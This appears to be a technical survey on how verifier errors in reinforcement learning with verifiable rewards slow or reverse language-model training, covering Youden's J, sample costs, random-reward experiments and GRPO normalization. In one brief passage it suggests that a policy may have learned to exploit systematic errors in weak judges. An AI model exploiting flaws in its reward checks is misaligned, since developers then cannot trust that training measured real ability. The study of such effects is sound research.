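| Type of question | J when 40% of keys are wrong | Share of wrong keys at which J reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.20 | 50% |
| Four options | 0.47 | 75% |
| Ten options | 0.56 | 90% |
| Free-form answer | about 0.60 | close to 100% |

With four options, J changes sign only when 75% of the answer keys are wrong, at which point a key is equally likely to list any of the four. When 60% are wrong, the key still lists the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, so the right answer gets the highest average reward.

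Free-form answers, such as numbers, can be wrong in so many ways that a random wrong key almost never matches a wrong response. The FPR is then close to 0 and J is close to 1 − η. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used the model's own most common answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were right because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. The 92% somewhat overstates the quality of the keys, since a model that is usually wrong should get a reward of 0 for most of its responses anyway.

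*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out a major difference from ordinary classification, where every wrong label affects training. In RLVR, a wrong key affects training only if the model produces the matching answer. The gradients show why. If a model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the usual logarithmic loss with respect to that label's log-odds has size 0.99. The gradient of expected reward has size 0.01 × 0.99, a hundredth as much.

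Yang and colleagues replaced some of the answer keys for 800 mathematics problems with strings the model would almost never write. All responses to such a problem get a reward of 0, so the problem has no effect on training under GRPO. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. After training, it averaged 44.5% with a tenth of the keys replaced, 38.7% with three tenths and 36.1% with half. Training still improved the model considerably with half the keys replaced, but the improvement shrank as more problems were wasted.

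*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar pattern with plausible wrong keys, made by randomly changing the correct numbers. Results were still good with 60% wrong keys. With 90%, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with a correct key, even though its training data still had about 120 correct keys. The formula gives a J of about 0.1 in that case, so a positive J does not ensure that training will help much.

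The formula also assumes that the verifier draws a new wrong option each time it marks a response. Real answer keys do not change between attempts, and their errors may match the model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that five newer algorithms were no more robust than GRPO in that case.

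## How much slower is learning?

When J is positive, a noisy verifier slows training without changing which policy is best. Training may need more update steps and more sampled responses. For plain policy gradient, the number of steps grows as 1/J, and the number of responses needed for equally reliable progress grows roughly as 1/J². When correct answers are rare, false positives can push the number of responses needed far above 1/J².

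### The cost in steps

Class-conditional noise shrinks the expected gradient by the factor J. Each change in the parameters is the gradient times a number called the learning rate, so if the learning rate stays the same, the expected step shrinks by the same factor. With small steps, training follows the same average path at J times the speed. A run that would take 1,000 steps with a perfect verifier takes about 1,430 at J = 0.7 and about 3,330 at J = 0.3.

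Rad and colleagues give the same rule of thumb that training needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5, although the formula they print beside this example has the ratio of speeds inverted. Their equation is for GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation changes the exact factor. It also describes only the average update and leaves out the randomness in which responses the model samples. They treat that randomness separately and compare it to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population.

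If only the average update mattered, the noise would do almost no harm, because the trainer could restore the original speed by dividing the learning rate by J.

### The cost in data

A higher learning rate magnifies the whole update, including its random part. For the earlier one-parameter policy with 30% accuracy, the running example's noise lowered the average gradient from 0.21 to 0.147. With the mean reward as the baseline, the standard deviation of the gradient from a single response rises slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20. Dividing the gradient by 0.7 restores the average to 0.21 but raises the standard deviation to 0.28. Averaging over n responses divides the standard deviation by √n, so matching the original precision takes about 2.4 times as many responses.

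J is squared in 1/J² because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of responses. If the signal halves and the noise stays the same, restoring the ratio takes four times as many responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language models as agents, proves an upper bound on this ratio that also rises with the square root of the number of samples.

The table compares four ways a trainer can respond to the noise when J = 0.7, all of which make the same expected progress. Every figure is relative to a run with a perfect verifier. The figures hold if the random part of each response's gradient is as large as before and the gradient changes little over that stretch of training.

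| Adjustment | Learning rate | Steps | Responses per step | Total responses | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer | 1 | 1.43 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Raise the learning rate | 1.43 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.04 |
| Raise the learning rate and sample more | 1.43 | 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Lower the learning rate and train longer | 0.7 | 2.04 | 1 | 2.04 | 1 |

Training for 1/J times as many steps restores the expected progress but leaves the outcome more variable. Restoring reliability as well takes 1/J² times as many responses, whether the trainer uses more responses per step or more steps.

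Which cost matters more depends on the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define a noise scale for gradients:

noise scale = total variance of the gradient from one example / squared length of the average gradient

With the best learning rate for each batch size, they estimate the progress per step as

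progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

Multiplying the average gradient by J multiplies the noise scale by about 1/J² and leaves the maximum progress unchanged. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 responses with a perfect verifier, which makes it about 2,040 at J = 0.7. With batches of 100 responses, training takes 1.95 times as many steps with the noisy verifier as with the perfect one. With batches of 1,000 it takes 1.52 times as many, and with batches of 100,000 only 1.01 times. In a very large batch the random parts of the gradient nearly cancel, so a higher learning rate makes up for almost all of the reduction in the average gradient.

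The formula comes from a rough approximation to the loss, and McCandlish and colleagues say its derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions. They still found it a helpful guide on tasks from image classification to the video game Dota 2. The same ratio of variance to squared signal appears in current work on language models, including *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses it to compare GRPO with other algorithms. According to *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), gradients in RLVR have a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than those in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers. RLVR is therefore more exposed to the 1/J² slowdown at the same batch size.

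### How many responses separate two policies?

The cost in data can also be worked out without gradients. Suppose that one policy is right 50% of the time and another 60%, and that an experimenter sees only the verifier's verdicts. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two policies are in fact equally good. These are common choices in the design of experiments. They require the expected difference in acceptance rates to be 2.8 times its standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the false alarms and 0.84 for the power. If v₁ and v₂ are the two acceptance rates, the number of responses needed from each policy is

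n = 2.8² × [ v₁(1 − v₁) + v₂(1 − v₂) ] / (v₁ − v₂)²

The expression v(1 − v) is the variance of a single verdict.

| Verifier | J | Acceptance rates | Responses per policy | Multiple of the perfect verifier's number | 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 50% and 60% | 384 | 1 | 1 |
| FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 | 0.7 | 55% and 62% | 773 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Symmetric noise at 35% | 0.3 | 50% and 53% | about 4,350 | 11.3 | 11.1 |

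The noise multiplies the difference v₁ − v₂ by J, and therefore the denominator by J². The numerator barely changes, because v(1 − v) is close to its maximum of 0.25 when the acceptance rate is near one half. The 1/J² rule is therefore accurate here.

Training has to extract the same information from the same verdicts as a significance test would. Both calculations assume that the verifier errs independently on each response. Errors shared by a whole group behave differently. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also shows that clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the policy, undermines simple scaling arguments.

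### When correct answers are rare

If the two policies are right 1% and 2% of the time, as might happen on very hard problems, telling them apart with a perfect verifier takes about 2,300 responses from each policy. With the verifier that has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, it takes about 53,000, or 23 times as many, although 1/J² is still only 2.04.

Learning is slower because verifier noise makes the difference in accepted responses between the two policies smaller and more variable. In 10,000 responses from each policy, the noisy verifier accepts on average 90 correct and 1,980 incorrect responses from the weaker policy, and 180 correct and 1,960 incorrect responses from the stronger one. The totals are 2,070 and 2,140, a difference of 70 with a standard deviation of about 58. With a perfect verifier, the average totals would be 100 and 200, a difference of 100 with a standard deviation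 of about 17.

The variance of a verdict splits into three parts:

v(1 − v) = J² s(1 − s) + s × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − s) × FPR(1 − FPR)

The first part of the variance comes from real differences in correctness, the second from random rejection of correct responses, and the third from random acceptance of incorrect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract rescaled versions of the last two parts to estimate the variance of the true reward from noisy verdicts. In the running example, real differences make up about half of the variance at 50% accuracy but 3% at 1% accuracy, where random acceptance of incorrect responses makes up 96%.

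When nearly every response is wrong, the learning signal is weak, but a perfect verifier partly compensates because its verdicts hardly vary and each rare acceptance stands out. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) shows that the gradient of accuracy s equals s(1 − s) times the gap between the average ∇ log π of correct responses and that of incorrect ones. For the same gap, the gradient is about 25 times smaller at 1% accuracy than at 50%. With a perfect verifier, the variance of the reward is also s(1 − s), so it falls by the same factor. With an FPR of 0.2, the variance only falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so most of the noise remains while the signal shrinks.

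For example, when a policy with 1% accuracy samples responses in groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no correct response. With a perfect verifier, those groups leave the model unchanged. With the noisy verifier, 84% of groups contain both accepted and rejected responses and so change the model, but only 8% of all groups contain a correct response. Most updates therefore favour some wrong answers over others at random. These effects cancel on average, but they add randomness to training.

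In the running example, random acceptances of wrong answers add more variance to the reward than real differences in correctness do whenever accuracy is below about 33%. In general, this threshold is FPR(1 − FPR) / J². Even an FPR of 1% matters if the policy is right only 1% of the time.

For very accurate policies, wrong answers are the rare events instead, and random rejections of correct answers hide them. The next table gives the number of responses needed, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect verifier, for three verifiers, each with a J of 0.7.

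| Verifier | 1% against 2% | 50% against 60% | 98% against 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 | 23 | 2.0 | 14 |
| FPR 0.3, FNR 0 | 30 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| FPR 0, FNR 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 30 |

The amount of data needed therefore depends on more than J. On hard problems, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer needs only about 1/J times as much data as a noiseless one, because it merely discards 30% of the rare successes. A verifier with the same J whose only errors are false positives needs about 20 times more. This may be one reason why Gupta and Joshi found, in training experiments on code generation, that false positives do more damage than false negatives at equal J.

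When correct answers are rare, a developer gains more from reducing false positives than false negatives. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, telling a 1% success rate from a 2% one takes 23 times as many samples as it would with a perfect verifier. Removing every false negative lowers that multiple to 18, while lowering the FPR to 0.01 and leaving the FNR unchanged lowers it to just under 2.

### Bounds from learning theory

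Wang and colleagues prove a sample bound for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Their learner knows the error rates and replaces each noisy reward by (r̃ − FPR) / J, which equals the true reward on average. In the running example, an acceptance counts as 1.14 and a rejection as −0.29. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that the learner can query a simulator about any action in any state. Under these conditions, the number of queries sufficient for a nearly optimal policy grows as

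1 / det(C)²

where C is the confusion matrix and det(C) its determinant. For binary rewards the determinant is J. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7.

This upper bound guarantees that a certain number of samples is enough, but it does not prove that any algorithm needs that many. The proof uses only the range of the corrected rewards, which is 1/J times as wide as the range of the true rewards, and not how often each value occurs. The corresponding bound for a perfect verifier therefore does not reflect how little the rewards vary when successes are rare. The ratio of the two bounds is 1/J² at every level of accuracy, so it leaves out the extra samples that false positives require on hard problems.

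Research on bandits provides a more precise answer. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies learners that earn the true reward but observe only a corrupted version of it. The motivation is privacy, since users of a recommender system can randomize their feedback so that no single answer reveals what they think. For binary rewards, the average feedback is again FPR plus J times the average reward.

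They prove that over a long period T, any algorithm that performs well on all such problems must have a regret of at least about

log T × sum over the worse arms of [ Δ / d ]

Here Δ is how far the arm's average reward falls below the best arm's, and the divergence d measures how much evidence one observation gives that the arm is worse. The regret in this limit is unavoidable, and the paper also gives two algorithms that match it.

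For two arms with the running example's error rates, the limit agrees closely with the sample sizes above. When the average rewards are 50% and 60%, d falls from 0.0204 with perfect feedback to 0.0102 with noisy feedback, so the minimum regret doubles. When they are 1% and 2%, d falls from 0.0031 to 0.00015, so the minimum regret becomes about 21 times as large.

Gajane and colleagues also derive a simpler upper bound, proportional to log T / (ΔJ²), by replacing d with twice the squared difference in average feedback. For 1% against 2%, the replacement understates the evidence per observation by a factor of 1.5 with noisy feedback but by nearly 16 with perfect feedback. The simpler bound is still valid, but comparing its values with and without noise again leaves out most of the penalty.

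Their algorithms require the error rates as input because they allow different rates for different arms. In one of their experiments, the best arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the others 80%, but the feedback is wrong 40% of the time for the best arm and 10% for the others. The best arm then produces positive feedback 58% of the time and the others 74%, so a learner that treats the feedback as the true reward prefers a worse arm. This can't happen when all arms share the same error rates and J is positive.

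## What happens when the two error rates sum to one or more?

If the FPR and FNR sum to exactly one, J is zero and the expected reward, FPR + Js, no longer depends on accuracy, so the verdicts give training no guidance. If they sum to more than one, J is negative and less accurate policies receive a higher expected reward, so the verdicts guide training towards wrong answers.

### No information at J = 0

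A verifier with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.7 accepts 30% of incorrect responses and 30% of correct ones. Every policy therefore has an expected reward of 0.3 and is optimal, including one that is never right. All policies also tie if the verifier flips a fair coin, accepts everything or rejects everything.

These verifiers still have different effects on a training run. If the verifier accepts everything, all GRPO advantages are zero and the model does not change. If it flips coins, positive and negative advantages occur at random, so each update changes the model. Rad and colleagues show that at J = 0 every level of accuracy is an equilibrium for the average update, but a single run can drift from its starting point.

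Under class-conditional noise, J = 0 means that the reward is statistically independent of the response. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that if training uses correctness only to generate this reward, changing the definition of a correct answer, even to its opposite, does not change the probability of any possible course of training. Such a run may still change the model's accuracy, but not because the rewards indicate which answers are right.

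When the two error rates sum to one, the verdict is independent of correctness, but a trainer may add other rewards that still carry information. In the programming experiments of Plesner and colleagues, a response without a properly marked block of code gets −0.25 regardless of noise in the test results, so the model could still learn to format its code even with half of those results reversed.

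### Reversal below zero

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of incorrect responses and only 10% of correct ones. Its FPR is 0.8, its FNR is 0.9 and its J is −0.7, so

expected verifier reward = 0.8 − 0.7s

A policy that is always right earns 0.1 on average, one that is right half the time earns 0.45, and one that is always wrong earns 0.8. The difference in average reward between two policies is still J(s₁ − s₂), but J is negative, so the whole ranking reverses. The expected gradient is still J times the clean gradient, so it points in the opposite direction.

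In the equation of Rad and colleagues, accuracy has two equilibria, at 0 and 1, whenever J is not zero. With a positive J, accuracy moves towards 1 from any starting point in between, and with a negative J it moves towards 0. The second destination is much easier to reach. A model may never be able to answer every question correctly, but it can answer every question wrongly by writing nothing. (A later section covers training runs at J = 0 and J = −0.1.)

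If the error rates differ between prompts, the sign of J matters for each prompt separately. Suppose J is 0.7 on 90% of prompts and −0.1 on the rest. The average J is 0.62, but the policy with the highest expected reward answers the first group correctly and the second group incorrectly.

Under symmetric noise with error rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 50%. With unequal rates, the 50% limit applies to their average, not to each rate. A verifier that rejects 80% of correct responses and accepts 10% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.1, so it still ranks policies correctly. One that rejects 50% of correct responses and accepts 60% of incorrect ones has a J of −0.1.

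In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, J = −1, by rewarding every wrong answer and no right ones. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model's mathematical ability declined rapidly. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model judge applies to a response. Training on negated rubrics lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, which they interpret as the effect of a negative J.

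### Swapping accept and reject

A trainer who knows that J is negative can correct the problem by reversing every verdict. The reversed verifier accepts what the original rejected, so its FPR is 1 − FPR and its FNR is 1 − FNR. Its index is therefore

1 − (1 − FPR) − (1 − FNR) = FPR + FNR − 1 = −J

Reversing the verdicts of the verifier with error rates of 0.8 and 0.9 gives error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, as in the running example, where J = 0.7. The reversal loses no information, because it can be undone. It also leaves the variance of a verdict, v(1 − v), unchanged, since it only swaps v and 1 − v. Separating two policies therefore takes the same number of responses with either version. Among verifiers of this kind, only those with J = 0 are useless, and one with J = −1 is as informative as a perfect verifier.

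The symmetry also holds for GRPO's advantages. Plesner and colleagues point out that replacing every reward r in a group by 1 − r changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. The mean m becomes 1 − m, so each reward's difference from the mean changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same. If the verifier accepts three responses out of eight, those three have advantages of 1.29 and the other five have advantages of −0.77. After the replacement, the three have advantages of −1.29 and the other five have advantages of 0.77.

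This remedy requires knowing the sign of J, which a trainer cannot determine from the verdicts alone. An acceptance rate of 45% could come from a policy with 36% accuracy and the running example's verifier, or from a policy with 50% accuracy and the reversed one. To find the sign, the trainer needs some responses whose correctness is known from another source. A single reversal also cannot fix a verifier whose J is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

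### High accuracy can hide a negative J

A verifier can have a negative J even when its accuracy is high. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a common way to summarize a verifier, but when most responses are wrong, a verifier can be accurate by rejecting nearly everything. Suppose 5% of responses are correct, and a verifier accepts 2% of the correct ones and 3% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 92% of the time, but its J is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01.

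The table compares this verifier with three others on the same responses. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct.

| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Accuracy | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nearly everything | 2% | 3% | 92% | 3.4% | −0.01 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 95% | none accepted | 0 |
| Running example | 90% | 20% | 80.5% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
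| Accepts nearly everything | 100% | 90% | 14.5% | 5.5% | 0.1 |

The two most accurate verifiers are the only ones that cannot train a better policy. The least accurate one has a positive J, so its expected reward is still higher for correct answers, although learning would be slow.

Accuracy is misleading here because it weights the two error rates by how common correct and incorrect responses are. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so it exceeds 50% exactly when J is positive. The first verifier would score 49.5% on such a set.

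Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with judges of at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, while judges of at least 92% accuracy improved it. These figures do not show that J was negative for the weaker judges, because accuracy alone does not determine the sign of J. In the table, a verifier with 80.5% accuracy has a J of 0.7, and one with 92% accuracy has a J below zero. The weaker judges may instead have made systematic errors that the policy learned to exploit.

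### Precision and the sign of J

Precision has a simple relation to J. A response is both correct and accepted with probability s(1 − FNR), and the verifier accepts a response of either kind with probability FPR + Js. Dividing the first by the second gives the precision. Subtracting the policy's accuracy s then gives

precision − s = s × (1 − FNR − FPR − Js) / (FPR + Js) = J s(1 − s) / (FPR + Js)

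because 1 − FNR − FPR is J. If the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts some responses, then s(1 − s) and the denominator are both positive. The difference therefore has the same sign as J. Accepted responses are correct more often than the policy's average exactly when J is above zero.

In the example with 5% correct responses, the first verifier accepts 10 correct and 285 incorrect responses out of 10,000. Only 3.4% of the responses it accepts are correct, so choosing responses at random would be better. The running example's verifier raises the share of correct responses from 5% to 19.1%.

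One simple training method is to teach the model to imitate only the accepted responses. If the imitation is perfect, the new policy's accuracy equals the verifier's precision on the old policy's responses, and each round multiplies the odds of a correct response by (1 − FNR)/FPR. In the running example this factor is 4.5, so accuracy rises from 5% to 19%, then 52%, then 83%. For the verifier that accepts 2% of correct and 3% of incorrect responses, the factor is two thirds, so accuracy falls from 5% to 3.4% and then 2.3%.

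Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a verifier is harmful. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree about whether developers should prioritize precision or J. They also cite a verifier with 25% to 39% precision that still helped training when its verdicts were used to weight the model's own votes.

### Random rewards that raised accuracy

The main objection to the prediction for J = 0 comes from an experiment with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each response received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the model was trained with true rewards.

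Rewards of this kind have an FPR of 0.5, an FNR of 0.5 and a J of zero. Accuracy also rose by 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, all of which give a J of zero. The model did not change when the probability was 0.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers that matched a wrong label, which they chose because the model often gave it. Accuracy rose by 24.1 points, although this reward never accepts a correct answer to the training question. Its errors are not class-conditional, because it accepts one wrong answer and rejects the others. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the truth, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

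Neither kind of reward worked reliably on other models. Llama models from Meta and OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the effect nearly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the model's training data cutoff. True rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that random rewards help because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if most of the responses with positive advantages are correct, most of those with negative advantages are correct too. Researchers have proposed three other explanations.

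Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits each change in a token's probability in proportion to its current probability. A likely token's probability can therefore rise by more than an unlikely one's, so the average update can favour outputs the model already tends to produce, even though the average advantage is zero.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code while solving a problem, without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. It was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without training.

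Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also blame the algorithm. They found that under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and the related algorithm PPO. On a small problem without a language model, GRPO was biased toward choices that were already likely, while the plain policy gradient was not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping, where Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain, and sometimes fell with it. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so a much smaller bias could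 still matter after hundreds of updates.

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the test questions before, and that random rewards make it easier for the model to recall answers it has memorized. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark newer than the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate was zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

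Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on automatically generated arithmetic expressions to remove the effect of memorization. True rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may also come from a low starting accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's usual chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the gain only recovered this loss. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiment, a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also question the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, by comparing them with official and standardized evaluations.

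**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, but then training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping, while a smaller Qwen model did not gain as much. *Mirage or Method?* similarly links such surprising results to whether the model can already solve the task within a few attempts. The Llama result could still reflect contamination, because Chen and colleagues state that both its base model and its teacher show signs of it on MATH-500.

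Their theory also does not explain why strong models become more accurate, although it can explain why their training is steadier. It measures the damage from random rewards as the total advantage that correct responses lose compared with a perfect verifier, before division by the standard deviation. For n correct responses in a group of G, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, this is 4 with 8 correct responses and 3 with 12. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that a perfect verifier would give the correct responses, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The damage is smaller for a strong model only because there is less signal to remove.

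### Evidence from partly trained models

The newest evidence, from Mao and colleagues, does not completely fit any of the three explanations. They took checkpoints saved during OLMo-2-7B's original training and trained each on synthetic arithmetic problems. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training gained an average of 79.5 points from true rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

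Since the problems were synthetic, leaked test questions cannot account for the whole effect. The model's initial accuracy was also low, so its strength is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version 0.6. With the other set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The difference must come from the models themselves, not from how many correct responses happened to be rewarded.

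The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen a useful way of working that the prompt already brings out.

The effect is unreliable. Across twelve versions from the later stage of OLMo-2's training, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 for only three. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute over the mechanism unresolved. Contamination and a low starting point probably explain much of the original Qwen result, but not the gains on synthetic problems.

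### Expected reward and actual training

None of these results contradicts the theorem, which concerns expected reward. At J = 0, a policy with 71% accuracy earns the same expected reward as one with 49%. To predict that accuracy will stay the same, we must also assume that an optimizer without a signal has no other systematic effect on accuracy.

That assumption can fail even if the updates are unbiased. For example, a policy might have one parameter, the log-odds of a correct response, and start at 13.5% accuracy. If random updates raise the parameter by 2 in half of all runs and lower it by 2 in the other half, accuracy ends at 54% or 2%. Average accuracy therefore rises to 28%, although the average parameter has not changed. If accuracy started at 50%, the same updates would leave its average at 50%, so this effect alone would not explain the Qwen result.

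The same side effects can occur whether J is positive or negative, so a rise in accuracy during training does not prove that the verifier is informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing any new reward with random rewards, on several model families and on benchmarks newer than the models. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, true rewards raised MATH-500 accuracy by only 7.7 points more than coin-flip rewards did.

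## Does the result hold for the algorithms that train language models?

On any single prompt, GRPO with a positive J still pushes the model towards correct answers on average. How much the noise slows learning depends on the policy's current accuracy, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. A KL penalty of fixed strength makes a larger difference because the noise then changes the best policy, so even unlimited training ends at a lower accuracy than it would with a perfect verifier.

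### Group normalization

Suppose that the group is large. Its mean reward is then close to the acceptance rate v = FPR + Js, and its standard deviation is close to √(v(1 − v)). A correct response has an expected reward of FPR + J, which exceeds v by J(1 − s). An incorrect one has an expected reward of FPR, which falls short of v by Js. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

expected advantage of a correct response = J(1 − s) / √(v(1 − v))

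expected advantage of an incorrect response = −Js / √(v(1 − v))

The gap between them is J / √(v(1 − v)), as Rad and colleagues also find. With a perfect verifier it is 1 / √(s(1 − s)). The ratio of the two gaps is the strength of the learning signal relative to clean training:

relative signal = J × √(s(1 − s)) / √(v(1 − v))

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise multiplies GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt by exactly this factor. The factor equals the correlation between the verdict and true correctness, so it has the same sign as J and never exceeds 1. The table gives its value for three verifiers with a J of 0.7. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, every entry would be 0.70.

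| Verifier | 5% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| FPR 0.3, FNR 0 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| FPR 0, FNR 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

When a policy is nearly always wrong, rewards without verifier noise hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of a rare success. Randomly accepting wrong answers keeps the standard deviation high and removes most of this magnification. Likewise, when a policy is nearly always right, randomly rejecting correct answers removes most of the magnification of its rare failures.

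Two verifiers with the same J can therefore produce average updates of very different sizes. Suppose J = 0.3 and the policy has 13% accuracy. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses and accepts no incorrect ones accepts 3.9% of all responses, and the gap in expected advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 1.55. A verifier that accepts every correct response and 70% of incorrect ones accepts 73.9% of all responses, and the gap is 0.68. The first gap is 2.3 times the second. The gaps are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the second verifier's gap is larger. With plain policy gradient, both verifiers would produce the same average update, and only the random variation around it would differ.

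### The balance between prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO maximizes when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. The function 2 arcsin(√s) has slope 1 / √(s(1 − s)), which is the clean gap. With large groups and a perfect verifier, the average GRPO update therefore follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√s) over prompts, rather than of the average of s. Under class-conditional noise, it follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√v). Rad and colleagues use a function with the same slope to study a single prompt.

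Replacing s by v would be harmless inside a straight-line function, but the arcsine is curved. Noise can therefore change the ranking of policies under GRPO's own objective, even when every prompt has the same two error rates. Here are two policies on two equally common prompts, with the running example's verifier:

| Policy | Accuracy on first prompt | Accuracy on second prompt | True average | GRPO objective, perfect verifier | GRPO objective, noisy verifier |
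|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 31% | 1.028 | 1.388 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 30% | 1.107 | 1.382 |

With a perfect verifier, GRPO favours policy B because it gives so much weight to the prompt that the model rarely solves. The noise removes much of that extra weight, so the objective favours policy A instead. Here the noisy ranking agrees with true accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

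The theorem about expected reward still holds, but normalized GRPO does not maximize expected reward across prompts, with or without noise. Like error rates that vary between prompts, this matters only when improvements on different prompts trade off against each other.

### The course of training

The equation of Rad and colleagues for the average update on one prompt is called a mean-field equation. For a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of a correct answer, the average gradient is s(1 − s) times the gap in expected advantage. Accuracy in turn changes by s(1 − s) per unit of log-odds. With learning rate η,

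rate of change of s = η × [ J / √(v(1 − v)) ] × s²(1 − s)²

The right-hand side is zero at the two equilibria, accuracies of 0 and 1, and in between it has the same sign as J.

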